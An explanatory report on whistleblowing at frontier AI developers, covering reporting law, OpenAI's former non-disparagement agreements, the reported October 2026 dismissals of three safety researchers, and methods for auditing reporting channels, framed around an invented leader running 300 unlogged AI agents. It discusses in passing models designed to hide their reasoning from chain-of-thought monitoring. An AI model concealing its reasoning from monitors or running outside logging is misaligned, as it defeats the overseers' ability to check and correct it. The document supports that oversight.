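Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had offered him little protection, and without that coverage a former employee might have had to choose between the money and the right to criticise the company.

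The engineers in the invented case have more bargaining power than most people who report a leader, because the directors want their help and know that the chief executive has asked who complained. Each of them could ask the audit committee for a short agreement:

> Until 9 June 2027, [company] will not dismiss [name] or reduce her pay, rating or duties unless the chair of the audit committee has approved written reasons. In return, [name] will remain available for interviews about case [number] during that period, including after she leaves the company. This agreement is a binding contract and overrides any conflicting company policy. Nothing in it limits her right to report to a government agency.

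Her lawyer should check the agreement before she signs. A court may refuse to enforce the company's promise if the company gets nothing in return, so the agreement includes interviews after she has left, when she would otherwise owe the company much less help. Someone with authority to bind the company, other than the chief executive, should sign it.

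## Reporting outside the company

Suppose the board does not act. On Friday 12 June the audit committee's chair tells the three engineers that the chief executive was entitled to waive logging, and the training team adds the agents' output to Monday's run without reviewing it. The engineers can still go to a government agency, a journalist or an outside safety researcher. Few of them could do much about the missing logs, and the law protects only some of these disclosures.

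### When to go outside

An employee does not have to finish with the internal channels first. In the United States she can report a suspected violation of law to a government agency on the day she discovers it. But a company can usually stop its own agents faster than an agency could, so an outside report makes most sense in one of these situations:

- someone could come to serious harm soon, and the company is not preventing it;
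- someone is likely to destroy the evidence;
- everyone who could judge the report took part in the conduct or answers to someone who did;
- the company has had a fair chance to respond and has not dealt with the problem.

The urgency affects whom she should tell. If the leader's agents were attacking a power company, she should call the FBI that night. If the chief executive had ordered an administrator to delete the copied logs, she should call her own lawyer, who can demand in writing that the company keep the logs and can alert an agency.

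In the invented case, security has already copied the logs, and training on unreviewed examples is unlikely to hurt anyone soon, so the engineers' best reason for going outside the company is the board's response. If the directors had had the examples reviewed, heard the head of security and explained their decision, disagreeing with it would not be reason enough. Instead, nobody looked at the examples, and the chair ignored the rule that the head of security must agree to any waiver. That justifies a confidential report to an authority, if one has the power to act.

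If the company promised in its published safety framework to log all internal use, the engineers can tell California's Attorney General that it is violating SB 53:

> I work at [company], a large frontier developer. It states in its published framework, "We log all internal use of our frontier models." From about 1 June 2026, roughly 300 agents of one of these models ran through an account that skips the normal logs. I reported this internally on 9 June (case [number]). On 12 June a director told me that the chief executive had been entitled to allow it. I believe the company is violating SB 53. The computing charges and the account's history are on company systems, and I have copied neither. Please keep my name confidential, and speak to me before you contact the company, because very few people knew these facts.

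She leaves out the model's name and what the agents wrote, which the state can request if it needs them.

The Attorney General almost certainly could not stop Monday's run. The engineers' lawyer could therefore also write to the other independent directors over the weekend and quote the promise in the framework, since the chair may have thought the company was only bending its own rules.

If the framework contains no such promise, the engineers could still take the matter to the other directors, or ask an outside expert in general terms how worried they should be. But they may have to accept that no authority can act.

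### Comparing the recipients

The table assumes that the employee works in California, except where it mentions the EU.

| Recipient | What it can do | What she may disclose | Does the law protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Refer the report to the right agency; sue a large developer for violating SB 53 | Facts suggesting a violation or, from a covered employee, a catastrophic risk; trade secrets only in confidence | Yes, if she has reasonable cause for her belief |
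| Federal agencies | Investigate and enforce their own laws, such as those on investor fraud (SEC), consumer deception (FTC) or hacking (FBI) | Facts relevant to those laws; trade secrets only in confidence | Usually, for a suspected violation of law |
| Congress | Question executives and hold hearings; committees can issue subpoenas | A general account; she should ask a lawyer before including secrets | Partly. California protects evidence given to a public body's inquiry, and Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of fraud |
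| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Demand documents, test models and fine providers | Facts suggesting a breach of the AI Act, including confidential ones needed to show it | In the EU, since 2 August 2026. Doubtful for someone working in California |
| Her own lawyer | Advise her, and report on her behalf | What the lawyer needs in order to advise her | Yes, within the limits of trade-secret immunity |
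| Nonprofit evaluator | Test a claim and publish findings, but not order changes | What the company has authorised in writing | Generally no |
| Journalist | Investigate and publish | Public facts, her opinions and her working conditions | Rarely, apart from some discussion of working conditions. In the EU, under strict conditions |
| The public | Put pressure on the company and on politicians | The same as for a journalist | The same as for a journalist |

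The Attorney General's hotline is the most natural place to report that a developer has broken a promise in its framework. The office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. Under the SB 53 provisions that FindLaw reproduces, developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a permanent notice at work or by writing to them each year. An engineer who has received the written notice has some evidence that her company considers her covered.

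A federal agency is more useful when the company has deceived someone. On 30 September 2026 the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. FTC staff might well want to know if a company had falsely told customers that it monitored all its agents.

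OpenAI includes Congress, but not journalists or evaluators, among the outside authorities to which its staff may report. It classifies unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

### Going public in the European Union

The European Commission opened the AI Office's reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the Office ask follow-up questions. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who use the tool to report a suspected breach of the AI Act, even if they have not reported it to their employer first.

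The Directive sets a higher bar for telling the public. It protects the employee only if she reasonably believed that her information was true and one of these conditions also applies:

1. She reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
2. She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
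3. She reasonably believes that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

OpenAI's policy summarises the first condition too loosely. It describes someone who has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without getting appropriate action, but under the Directive an internal report alone is not enough. An engineer in Dublin who told OpenAI's compliance team, waited three months and then called a newspaper could have no protection.

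If she reported to the AI Office on 5 October 2026, she would normally have to wait until 5 January 2027 before she could go public on the ground that it had failed to act. She could go public sooner if she reasonably believed that a model was about to cause irreversible damage, but this would be hard to show for 300 agents that wrote training examples.

### Contracts that kept people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement covered ordinary criticism as well as secrets, so a former safety researcher could have broken it by saying in public that the company was careless.

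Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. By his own account, the shares he risked by refusing made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox reported on OpenAI's agreements with departing employees the following month. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back former employees' shares. OpenAI said it had never used that power and would not. It also released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

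Kokotajlo also signed the June 2024 open letter from AI company staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous. The letter argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks than governments did and had little obligation to share it, which left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

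1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money already earned;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets;
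4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most controversial, because it would let an employee decide for herself that the proper channels had failed and then reveal a secret. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information needlessly, and said that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

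In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators, by requiring them to get the company's consent and give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy that October.

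Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. But former staff became more willing to speak. In April 2025, 12 of them asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Several, including Kokotajlo, also signed an open letter opposing the company's restructuring, Fortune reported.

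California has since turned part of the first two requests into law. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who goes to the press or an independent evaluator. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy grants the fourth request.

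### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026 after an investigation of their contact with an outside researcher. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

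The dispute grew out of two projects. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models designed to reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI and by August had written a similar one with colleagues. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

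The other project was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that they worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. He wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

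On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. The investigators found that some of the Signal chats with him on the researchers' personal phones had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

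#### What each side says

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR and to his use of "unsanctioned channels". Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Both also say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages.

Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had not acted when she asked the IT team to remove it. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

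OpenAI says the three fired employees mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In the reported statements, OpenAI did not identify the information or say who received it.

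All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and deny being The Information's source. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the publication. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals and has since hired Greenblatt.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three published a four-page letter to board members and safety committees on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere, set clear rules on working with outside groups, and keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations and stood by the dismissals. In its statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company also said it would continue to be "extremely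 forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

#### What the public record supports

OpenAI may be right that at least some of the three broke a rule, even if no secret left the company. Its policy treats the unauthorised use of another communication channel as misconduct in itself, and Korbak says he used Signal. The researchers may also be right that their advocacy contributed to the decision, because a company can use a real breach as an excuse to dismiss someone it already wanted to remove.

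An independent investigator would want to know what the messages contained, whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for discussing work on Signal, and who first suggested dismissing these three. None of this is public. The deleted messages may have contained the best evidence for either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also make it much harder for an employee to prove that she kept a secret.

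Balesni later posted that part of him wished the explanation were just a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer. The record does not show whether OpenAI retaliated, made an honest mistake or had good reasons.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. As members of the minority party, they could not force him to answer. No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published a finding.

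The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

If the three sued, their contact with METR would probably not count as a protected report, because METR is a private organisation. Their warnings inside OpenAI might count if they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of law. They would then have to connect those warnings to the dismissals.

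### Getting permission to talk to an evaluator

Korbak was officially METR's contact, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, but they and OpenAI still disagree about what was allowed. Greenblatt was both a METR contractor reading logs and an outside researcher campaigning against certain model designs. This made misunderstandings more likely, because permission to discuss the logs with him did not obviously cover discussing the designs.

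An employee should therefore get written permission before her first conversation with an evaluator. It tells her where the limits are, and if a new manager or an investigator later objects, she does not have to rely on anyone's memory. It could say:

> Until [date], [employee] may discuss [subject] with [named people] at [evaluator], in meetings and on [approved channel]. She may share [types of information] but not model weights, model designs or [other exclusions]. Everyone will keep their messages for [period]. She must ask [approver] before sharing anything else or using another channel.

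If she has already spoken to the evaluator informally, she should say so when she asks for permission, because permission that starts now does not cover earlier messages.

Anthropic has set a clearer default. In autumn 2026 it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic engineer could presumably discuss missing logs with METR, but should check the full list of exceptions first.

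An evaluator may be unable to publish what an employee says, even if the employee has permission to speak to it. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's four assessors, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If the invented leader worked at OpenAI, an engineer with permission to speak would do better to tell Apollo which computing bills to compare with which logs than to offer only her own account.

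### Asking for advice without revealing secrets

An employee may need technical advice before she knows whether she has anything to report. AIWI runs a service for this called Third Opinion. She can use its secure platform to send anonymous questions to independent experts whom she helps choose. The service is meant for questions that contain no confidential information.

The engineers in the invented case want to know how dangerous it is to train on the agents' output. They could ask:

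> A company trains a model on text written by another model and has no record of what that other model was doing when it wrote the text. How likely are problems to carry over, and how hard would they be to find and remove? What would you check first?

An expert can answer the question from published research, so the engineers should leave out the model, the number of agents and the date of the training run. They should also avoid adding details that each seem harmless, because an expert who knows the industry may be able to combine them and identify the company. If the expert asks which company it is, the engineers should not answer.

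An employee who asks an outside expert a question should use their own device and network, and have their lawyer read the question first if they are unsure about it. Trade-secret immunity would not cover a secret they gave the expert. The expert's answer also depends on a description the expert cannot check, so the employee should treat it as a reason to ask better questions at work, not as proof that the company is wrong.

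AIWI also offers grants towards whistleblowers' defence. It advocates for whistleblowers, so its staff's comments on a particular company may reflect that position.

### Security and the public's interest

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor or a foreign government could use a stolen design. In the same month as the dismissals, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. Secrecy can also protect the public. After the article about Astra appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If the technique the article described was real, publicising it might have encouraged competitors to copy it.

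But companies also use confidentiality to avoid embarrassment. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to. Koch helps run AIWI, so he is hardly neutral, but the piece gives good examples. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. METR's report then revealed much more about the scale of the attack.

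These examples are a strong argument for giving outsiders access and requiring companies to report incidents, but a weaker one for letting each employee decide which secrets to publish. An employee may not know what a competitor could learn from a document, and nobody can take it back once it is published.

The public's interest in disclosure and a company's interest in confidentiality conflict less often than companies suggest. The public needs to know that a company broke a promise, what harm could follow and whether anyone has fixed the problem, but it rarely needs details of the model's design. In the invented case, a competitor would learn almost nothing from the sentence "The company promised to log all use of its models and let 300 agents run without logs." The engineers should still give that sentence to the Attorney General rather than a newspaper, because the state can demand the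 supporting records and the law protects the engineers when they report to the Attorney General.

The conflict is real when the design itself is dangerous, as Balesni and Greenblatt believed about models that hide more of their reasoning. Even then, an employee can often argue for a general rule without describing her company's model, which is what Balesni says he did. If she can prove the danger only by revealing the design, she should ask her lawyer how to give it confidentially to an agency with the power to act. If no agency has that power, she is in the situation that the fourth request was meant to address, and she would have to choose between keeping a secret that she thinks is dangerous and publishing it with little legal protection.

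## Testing whether a reporting system works

The three engineers in the invented case reported their project leader. A director could not conclude from this alone that the company's reporting system works, because she would not know how many other teams had seen something similar and kept quiet.

### Why a policy and a low count prove little

A company can undermine its own written whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Meta's whistleblowing policies fourth among nine AI developers, but said Meta had weakened them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir about the company.

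Staff may also be afraid to use a good policy, or even to ask about it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public appeal to developers to publish their policies, quotes an AI employee who knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. An engineer there would have to reveal her interest in reporting before learning how to do it.

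A low number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both how much misconduct occurs and how willing staff are to report it. If staff at one company report half of 10 breaches and staff at another report a tenth of 50, both companies receive five reports, but the first has five unreported breaches and the second has 45.

AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since a well-run company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But the study is a good reason not to treat a year with few reports as evidence that a compliance team is doing well.

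### Twelve witnesses, three or one

Suppose that each person who sees a breach reports it with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. The chance that a single witness stays silent is 0.8, so the chance that all of *n* witnesses stay silent is 0.8 to the power *n*. The chance of at least one report is whatever remains:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

With 12 witnesses, this is 93%. With three it is 49%, and with one it is 20%.

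The figure of 0.2 is made up, but the pattern holds for any modest probability. If all 12 people the invented leader directs had known about the 300 agents, he very probably could not have kept them secret. Only three knew, so on these figures he had about an even chance of keeping the secret. A leader can improve his odds without threatening anyone, by dividing the work so that few people see all of it.

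The calculation also shows that a year without reports can be weak evidence that no breaches occurred. If a company has three breaches in a year, each seen by one person, the chance that it receives no reports is 51%.

#### When witnesses share the same fear

Real witnesses do not decide independently. They work for the same leader and have heard the same story about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that in half of all teams everyone is too frightened to report, while in the other half each witness reports with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of a report is quite different:

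| Witnesses | Independent decisions | Shared fear in half of teams |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even 1,000 witnesses would not raise the chance of a report above 50%, because nobody in a frightened team reports. A company in this position gains much more from finding and protecting those teams than from letting more people see each project.

Witnesses may also keep quiet because they expect someone else to report. If each person's chance of reporting is 20% in a team of three but about 5.4% in a team of 12, the larger team is no more likely to produce a report.

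#### When agents replace the staff

If the company replaced nine of the leader's 12 engineers with AI agents, the chance of a report would fall from 93% to 49%, assuming each engineer decides independently. To restore the 93% chance, each of the three remaining engineers would need a 59% chance of reporting. If only one engineer remained, she would need a 93% chance of reporting, which is a lot to expect when the leader writes her performance reviews.

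Agents could make up for this if they sent flags to security. But 300 copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all notice a problem or all miss it, so it is safer to count them as one witness. If that witness flags 90% of breaches and a single engineer independently reports 20%, the company hears about 92% of them. If the leader can switch off the flags, the figure drops to 20%, so an auditor should test the agents' channel as carefully as the human one.

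### Six measures and how each can mislead

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff awareness | Ask a random sample of staff how they would report their own manager | Staff can know the procedure and still distrust it |
| Time to first action | Count the hours until someone limits the harm, for example by pausing an account | A typical time can hide one report that waited for weeks |
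| Share of anonymous reports | Divide anonymous reports by all reports, and keep both totals | The share can fall because frightened people have given up |
| Share substantiated | Divide the reports that investigators confirmed by those they finished investigating | Investigators can lower it by dismissing awkward reports, and staff can raise it by reporting only what they can prove |
| Retaliation found | Compare reporters' ratings, pay and departures over the next year with those of similar colleagues | Zero may mean that nobody looked |
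| Reports about senior people | Count them separately and record who decided each one | A company has few executives, so one quiet year may mean nothing |

Directors need the number of signed and anonymous reports as well as the percentage that are anonymous. Suppose a company receives 20 signed and 20 anonymous reports one year, then 20 signed and five anonymous the next. The anonymous share falls from 50% to 20% because there are 15 fewer anonymous reports, not because more people signed their names. Directors who saw only the percentages could mistake the change for growing trust.

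The median time to first action can conceal a long delay on a serious report. If a company acts on 19 reports within a day but takes 60 days to act on the twentieth, which may be the one about an executive, its median is still one day or less. An automatic acknowledgement should not count as action.

A low substantiation rate for anonymous reports does not necessarily mean that the reports are false. SpeakUp, which sells reporting software, studied 41,170 reports and found that 45.8% of reporters logged back in to read the company's reply, according to Allwork.Space's *Corporate Whistleblowers Don’t Report And Walk Away* (2026). SpeakUp presents this as encouraging, but the figure also suggests that more than half of reporters never see follow-up questions from the investigator, who may then close a true report as unproven.

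The company usually decides what counts as retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and would presumably record no retaliation, although Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Someone outside management should classify such disputed cases, and directors should see how many there were.

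All six measures miss people who never use the company's channel. AIWI has collected 16 anonymous cases and six in which AI insiders raised concerns under their own names. It says anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. When a problem appears in the press, a director should ask whether anyone had reported it internally and, if not, why not.

### What outside assessors have found

AIWI grades companies on how much they publish about their reporting systems, not on how well those systems work. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy and enough detail for outsiders to judge it. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as outcomes, retaliation complaints and how much staff trust it.

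OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024. When Anthropic published its narrower policy in December 2025, it promised to monitor compliance and to use internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, Anthropic had already shared some usage figures informally in a review with METR, and would become the first AI company at Level 2 if it published regular reports. The Future of Life Institute's latest index, which uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, still gave all nine companies zero for measuring effectiveness.

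Publishing outcomes is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. The Future of Life Institute's index lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that publish such figures every year. Microsoft also develops AI, which makes it harder for its competitors to argue that publishing them is impractical, though a company-wide total would reveal little about reports on AI models. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the publication campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

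#### Two assessments of OpenAI's policy

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. AIWI's reviewers included a professor who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, an employment lawyer and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation. AIWI made 13 recommendations and called five critical. In January 2026, it found that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly met eight of the 13, including three of the critical ones.

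That is progress, but the count combines full and partial improvements. AIWI called the review preliminary and assessed only the written policy. It found no appeals process, no performance measures and no commitment to report regularly to the board on how staff use the system. OpenAI may do some of these things without saying so in the policy.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies. It scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the company's own survey answers. Items with no available information score zero. The index averages the items in each of five groups and gives the groups equal weight.

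| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Scores rose partly because of what companies disclosed. For instance, Anthropic's score for making its policy accessible rose from zero to 10 after it published one. The averages also hide large gaps. Anthropic came first because it got full marks on all four AI-specific items, even though it scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months and offering an appeal.

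The two assessors disagree about OpenAI. The institute's index gives it full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process. The index gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although AIWI had praised that feature in the 2024 policy and the Integrity Line still has it. Google's results also conflict. The index ranks it second, using Google's own survey answers, while AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. A director should use these scores to find weak points and then read the policy herself.

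AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compared seven developers and found wide differences in scope, protection and the independence of reviews. Many developers have also not publicly committed to an auditor who could test their reporting system. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and seven got zero for involving internal audit. They warn that a company's practice may differ from what it has written down.

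#### What AI staff say

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, for using official channels. A check that looked only for dismissals would miss the kind of retaliation this person feared.

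People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually worried about their employer, so these answers do not show how common such fears are. AIWI also has a survey on awareness, barriers to speaking up and how staff would disclose a concern. It is designed to exclude impostors, partly through trivial questions that only someone in the industry could answer, but this screening cannot make the volunteers representative.

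A company can survey all of its staff anonymously, and the Future of Life Institute suggests a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. This is reasonable for a whole company, but a company could easily meet it while one team was afraid to speak up. The hypothetical leader's 12 engineers would make up only 0.4% of a company of 3,000. Directors should ask for results by department, with groups large enough that no manager can work out who said what.

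### Trial reports and exercises

The audit committee can find out how compliance treats a report about an executive by inventing one. Its outside lawyer could send this through the anonymous line:

> [Invented executive] has told a research team to run agents of an unreleased model through an account called HERON-7, which skips the normal logs. I think the chief executive knows. Who will read this report?

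The executive should be fictitious because a rumour about a real person could outlast the test. Someone in human resources would have to add the name to the staff directory beforehand, or the first person to look it up would realise the report was a test. The lawyer then records when someone replied, whether anyone checked for conflicts of interest, who opened the file and when it reached a director. If the chief executive's assistant asks security about HERON-7, somebody has leaked the report. The lawyer should end the test before anyone questions employees or suspends a real account.

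Passing one trial is weak evidence that the system works. If compliance mishandles a fifth of reports about executives, it has an 80% chance of passing one trial and a 51% chance of passing three. The committee would need 11 trials for a better than 90% chance of catching the fault, and by then the staff would probably recognise the trials. It should combine an occasional trial with a review of how compliance handled real reports. Compliance also needs a firm rule to treat every report as real until the committee's chair says otherwise, or it could set aside a real report as a suspected test.

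Security can practise suspending a project leader to test whether the company could stop one, which a trial report cannot show. The leader agrees to take part without knowing the date and starts some harmless test agents. The head of security then orders the suspension, and an observer times how long it takes to close every route the leader has, including shared accounts, access keys and scheduled jobs. The leader's own account might be closed in five minutes while a scheduled job keeps starting agents all night.

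The leader should then try to get back in, for example by asking his deputy to restore the account. The observer also checks that the logs survived and that the rest of the team could continue its approved work. At least one exercise should be at night, and another should suspend the chief executive's access on the audit committee's order. If an administrator phones the chief executive for permission, the company has found a problem before a real incident.

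### What staff will tell an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can ask employees what they have seen, but the employees may not answer honestly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) collects research on why people censor themselves in such interviews. Employees fear retaliation from managers and colleagues, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Some want to protect their pay. Others worry that they will breach a confidentiality agreement, or that their answers will later help prove the company was negligent.

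Homewood and colleagues also cite a study which found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. This is a particular concern at AI developers because many employees own shares that could rise in value after a successful release. Most of the evidence comes from audits in other industries, so it does not show how often AI staff withhold information. More encouragingly, some research found that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management.

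The proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to tell the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. Paying a whole team a bonus for having no breaches could backfire, because everyone on the team would have a reason to hide one. Rewarding people for finding and fixing problems would be safer.

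In the invented case, a reviewer who interviewed only the three engineers would identify them to the leader. She should interview all 12 members of the team and people from several other teams, choosing the names herself from the full staff list. She could ask each of them, "If your project leader used a model without approval, whom would you tell, and what would happen to you afterwards?" The company should never receive her notes. The audit committee should hire and pay her, because a reviewer who hopes to sell management other services has a reason to be lenient.

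Some people will not admit even in private that they saw a breach and kept quiet. A survey can ask about this using a method called randomised response. Each employee is asked whether they saw a breach and did not report it, then secretly tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" does not incriminate anyone. If 600 of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 500 of those answers come from the coin, and the other 100 come from the 500 people who answered truthfully. This suggests that about 20% of staff, or 200 people, saw a breach and did not report it. If another 50 people did report one, the probability that a witness reports is 50 out of 250, or 0.2. A company could use this method to replace the invented figure in the witness calculation with its own estimate, although the method is far too imprecise for a team of 12.

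*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that government programmes work better if they pay rewards, protect people, accept anonymous reports, offer advice and have enough staff and money. Most of this probably applies inside a company too. But everyone in these cases spoke up, so the study is weaker evidence of what would persuade people who stay silent.

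### A checklist for directors and auditors

In this table, "unstated" means the company may do something but has not clearly committed to it in public. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by June 2026, so an outsider would have to mark most of their rows "unstated".

| Question | Evidence to ask for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages? | A trial exchange | Meets | Meets |
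| Does a report about the chief executive go to someone who does not work for him? | The route that a trial report took | Unstated; assessors disagree | Unstated |
| Does someone acknowledge each report within seven days? | Dates for the last 20 reports | Meets, for misconduct | Unstated |
| Can the reporting employee appeal to someone independent? | The last appeal and its result | Unstated | Unstated |
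| Does the company check for retaliation for at least 12 months? | Reporters' ratings, pay and departures | Fails; one optional check after 30 to 45 days | Unstated |
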